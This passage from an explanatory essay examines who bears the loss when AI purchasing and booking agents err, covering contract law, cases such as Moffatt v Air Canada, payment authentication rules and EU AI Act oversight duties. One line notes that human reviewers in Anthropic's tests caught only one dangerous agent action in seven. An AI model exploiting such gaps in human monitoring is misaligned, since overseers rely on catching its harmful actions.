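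Suppose 10,000 small hotels use the same purchasing agent, and each loses €50 a year because the agent confuses single items with packs. The builder could fix the fault for €200,000, which the hotels together would save in about five months. But the builder gains little from the fix unless it has to compensate its customers or fears losing them. The hotels could check the order forms themselves, but even five minutes a week at €30 an hour would cost each of them €130 a year, more than they lose to the fault, so it would probably remain.

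### Who could pay for a mistaken order

Suppose the owner again wants sixty sheets for no more than €1,200. This time the agent uses Northgate's ordinary website, where nobody checks signed limits, and orders sixty packs of ten on the hotel's trade account. The bill for 600 sheets at €19 each is €11,400.

| Who might bear the loss | When this could happen | The check they would have reason to add |
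|---|---|---|
| The hotel | It has to honour the order, and Northgate refuses a return | Approval for large orders, or a lower limit on trade credit |
| Northgate, the merchant | It knew, or perhaps should have known, that the order was a mistake | A warning about unusually large orders |
| The bank or another payment provider | It made a payment that the hotel hadn't authorised | A comparison of each payment with the owner's limits |
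| The builder | It broke its contract or a legal duty, and its terms don't exclude the loss | Tests with confusing order forms |

The bank is safe for now because it hasn't paid anything. The hotel is in the weakest position. When a business puts someone in charge of purchasing, a supplier can usually rely on that person's orders, even if they exceed a limit the supplier has never heard of, under a rule called apparent authority. That rule developed for human agents, and software isn't a legal person, so a court might instead treat the AI agent as a tool the hotel used to place its own order. The hotel would probably owe the money either way.

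The owner could improve her position by telling her twelve suppliers in one email that the agent may not order more than €1,200 of goods at a time. They couldn't then easily claim to have believed otherwise. Signed mandates would give her similar evidence.

A consumer often has a simpler remedy. In the EU and the UK, people who buy sheets online for their own homes can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery. Businesses don't have this right, and it doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help a traveller whose booking agent chose the wrong weekend.

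The hotel's best argument against Northgate is that a hotel with forty rooms doesn't need 600 double sheets. In many countries, a seller can't enforce an order that it knows is a mistake. But if Northgate's website accepted the order automatically, nobody there may have known about it.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's currency exchange led two customers' accounts to buy cryptocurrency from B2C2's trading program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Since no person had made the trades, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. A majority found he hadn't known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

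In the case of the sheets, this reasoning would favour Northgate unless its programmers had expected to profit from confused buyers. But the programs in *Quoine* always gave the same output for the same input. It is harder to say what a programmer expected of a language model, so courts may need a different test for sales agents that use one.

The hotel could also try to recover the money from the builder, but standard software contracts often limit the supplier's liability. EU product liability law won't help the hotel recover the cost of the extra sheets either. New rules cover defective software sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, for harms such as injury or damage to private property. The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims involving AI easier to prove, but it has been withdrawn, as AIhub notes.

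### American law on contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the Act, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

The official comments on the Act treat an electronic agent as a tool and make its user responsible for the results. They also allow courts to take into account that agents may one day act autonomously. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly accepts contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound by the contract. When an agent has exceeded its mandate, the two sides may disagree about whether this condition is met.

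Under the state Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the result, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule would help someone who typed 600 instead of 60 into a shop's automated order system. It is much less likely to help when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, and it doesn't apply to companies.

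### When a company's agent misleads a customer

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that he couldn't, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

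Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer on another page. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Other courts don't have to follow this decision, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an AI agent could have issued the refund itself. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent with more power. If the hotel's agent promised a guest free breakfast, the hotel would find it hard to blame the software.

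UK regulators have taken the same position on legal compliance. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) made clear that no UK regulator would accept "my agent did it" as a defence. The DRCF brings together the UK's regulators for competition and consumer protection (the CMA), finance (the FCA), personal data (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom).

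The paper also described a "many hands problem", which arises when the companies that supply the model, build the system and deploy it all contribute to a harmful outcome. The model's supplier can provide monitoring and emergency controls, the system's builder can adapt them to the job, and the deployer has to keep overseeing the system during use. If one of them does its part badly, the injured customer may not be able to tell which. The DRCF gave the example of a customer who struggles to contest an agent's decision to refuse a refund.

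On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement explains how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents and describes the regulators' work on them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes the regulators as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

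This position keeps the deployer's existing duties but doesn't settle who pays for a particular mistake. A regulator can fine a shop whose agent misleads customers, but a dispute between the hotel and Northgate over 600 sheets would still depend on their contract. The position also leaves the consumer's role unclear. The regulators want businesses to consider how people give an agent permission to act, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how people can put it right.

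The first large test came within weeks, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what it expected of companies bringing such agents to market. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the regulators wanted companies to meet the relevant requirements before launch and to assess later changes against them. By 24 November, Meta had amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed with the ICO to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

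The article also warns businesses about contracts that let a supplier update an agent at will. A shop might be happy for an agent to check an order's status but want to assess a new feature that requests refunds. If the builder enabled the hotel's agent to apply for trade credit, the hotel might be responsible for a power it never chose to grant. The owner should ask for a contract that keeps new powers switched off until she approves them.

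Personal data raises a further problem, because an agent that reads a mailbox also reads messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says the regulator expects companies to build privacy into agents from the start and to be able to show that they comply with the law. The ICO's detailed guidance is due in spring 2027. In March 2026, the CMA published guidance for businesses that deploy agents, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

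### Whom consumers trust and whom they would hold responsible

Consumers seem comfortable with agents that compare products but much less so with agents that buy them. Lewis Silkin's article reports a survey cited in a later DRCF report, in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The article doesn't name the survey or give its sample size, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

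Other surveys have found similar results. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for lower-stakes goods such as household supplies, though 31% would let it narrow down the choices for those supplies. The 11% appears to match the earlier figure by coincidence, since the questions were different.

YouGov polled British adults for GoCardless, which processes bank payments. According to GoCardless' *Black Friday*, only 13% said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next year, and 37% would want to approve every transaction if they had an agent that could pay. GoCardless sells a checkout for agents that keeps a person involved, so this result suits its business.

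The same survey asked who should put things right if an AI assistant paid the wrong amount or the wrong business. The most popular answer, at 44%, was the company that provides the agent, while 22% chose the payer, because the payer had given permission. These are opinions about who ought to be responsible, and the provider may not be legally liable in the way many of the 44% would want.

The surveys also suggest a commercial reason for oversight that doesn't depend on the law. In another survey cited by the DRCF, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People often say this about products they go on using, but even if only one in ten left, a company with a million customers would have good reason to prevent common errors. Companies have less commercial reason to prevent rare, expensive mistakes, because most customers never experience them.

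### Payments that the payer hasn't seen

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that the payer starts. The payer proves her identity in at least two ways, chosen from something she knows, something she has and something she is. The owner's banking app, for example, might use her phone and her fingerprint.

For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The bank must tell the payer both, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. This stops a criminal from raising a €100 payment to €1,000 after the payer has approved it.

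An advance mandate doesn't fit this rule well. In the earlier linen purchase, the owner signed a €1,200 limit on Monday, but she never saw or agreed to the exact payment of €1,140 that the agent made to Northgate on Wednesday. There are several ways around the problem, all with drawbacks:

- The bank could ask her again on Wednesday. This clearly complies, but the agent can't buy anything while she is on a plane.
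- The bank could use an exemption. Remote payments of up to €30 can go through without authentication, although the bank must ask again after a set number or total of them. That would cover the agent's €6 milk order but not its €40 soap order. The owner could also put Northgate on a list of trusted payees, but the bank can still insist on authentication.
- Northgate could collect the money itself, as a gym does with a monthly membership. The owner would authenticate once, when she agreed to the arrangement. The doubt is whether Northgate really starts the payment if the hotel's agent chose the goods and placed the order.
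- The agent could authenticate in her place. But an agent has no fingerprint, and showing it the amount doesn't obviously make her aware of it. Sharing her security codes with it could also break her contract with the bank.
- A business could use a payment system designed for companies, which can be exempt if the regulator accepts that it is equally secure. This is probably the most promising route for a hotel, but it isn't available to consumers.

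The EU has been preparing to replace these rules, so the details may change. The UK has similar rules. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA has asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. A firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI.

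Authentication affects who bears the loss. Under the Directive, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and if the bank skipped authentication, the customer generally bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Business customers can agree to less protection, so the hotel owner's position may depend on her bank's terms. If the bank paid €1,260 despite her signed €1,200 limit, she would have a good argument that she never authorised the payment. The €1,190 payment for the polyester sheets was within the limits she had signed, so her complaint would be about the goods, and the bank could reasonably refuse a refund.

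Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer before a transfer if it doesn't. If the account on the €20,000 kitchen invoice didn't belong to Hartmann Kitchens, the bank would issue a warning, but the agent might be the only one to read it. A bank that has given the warning is generally not liable if the payer goes ahead. The owner should therefore make sure that such warnings go to a person and that the payment waits for that person's answer.

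American law can be harsher on consumers whose agents overspend. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave her card or code to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

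If courts treated an AI agent like that relative, a woman who gave her agent a $100 limit could be liable for a $900 purchase. They might not, because the rule refers to a "person" and an agent is software. But a court might instead treat the software as her tool and decide that she made the transfer herself, in which case she could still be liable. A limit that the bank enforces would avoid this dispute.

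The Act covers only consumers' accounts. For an American hotel's bank transfers, state commercial law usually puts the loss on the hotel if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The hotel therefore has a strong reason to negotiate the procedure before it lets an agent use the account.

### Article 14 and the agents it leaves out

The rules on contracts and payments mainly determine who bears a loss, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires builders to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

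Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Passi and Singh want something similar for the hotel's bookkeeper.

However, both duties cover only high-risk systems. These are either AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, education, credit checks on individuals, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Ordering towels, answering email and booking flights aren't on the list, so most shopping and office agents probably fall outside Article 14, even when they can spend a lot of money.

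The same agent could count as high-risk if its job changed. The high-risk list includes AI that selects job applicants, and Mona, the agent that ran a café in Stockholm, hired baristas. A deployer can also take on the builder's duties by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. If the hotel's owner asked her purchasing agent to rank applicants for a kitchen job, she might have to meet the builder's design requirements.

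None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The duties for listed uses, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### Whether oversight duties suit fast agents

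The article *Regulating AI Agents* argues that oversight duties written for slower systems may not work for agents. Article 14 suits a system that gives a person an output and waits. If software ranks ten loan applicants, an employee can read the ranking and disregard it before anyone is refused a loan. An agent's output may be a payment that has already left the account, and its next action may follow within seconds, so the right to reverse an output offers very little protection.

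The evidence on human reviewers makes this objection stronger. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that they must catch. A company might train its reviewers, give them a stop button and keep good records, and they might still notice only one dangerous action in seven, as Anthropic's testers did.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action, and the builder can put some of the measures into the software. An agent that stops before large payments and otherwise works within enforced limits could plausibly comply. But nobody yet knows how regulators would judge such an arrangement, and they may not have to before December 2027.

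Another reply is that deployers already have legal duties, whatever happens to Article 14. The hotel must honour its contracts and protect its guests' data whether an employee or an agent does the work. These duties also leave the hotel free to choose the check that works best, such as a spending limit at the bank instead of having the manager approve every order.

That reply is convincing about who should answer for an agent, but less convincing about whether the threat of liability will produce enough oversight. Suppose a travel site's booking agent wrongly charges 1,000 customers €30 each, and only one in ten complains. If the site refunds only those who complain, it pays €3,000 for a €30,000 mistake, and a €5,000 check that would have prevented it will look like a waste of money. Regulators can partly correct this. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking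 consumer law, but it first has to find out about the charges, which is much easier if the site kept records of what its agent did.
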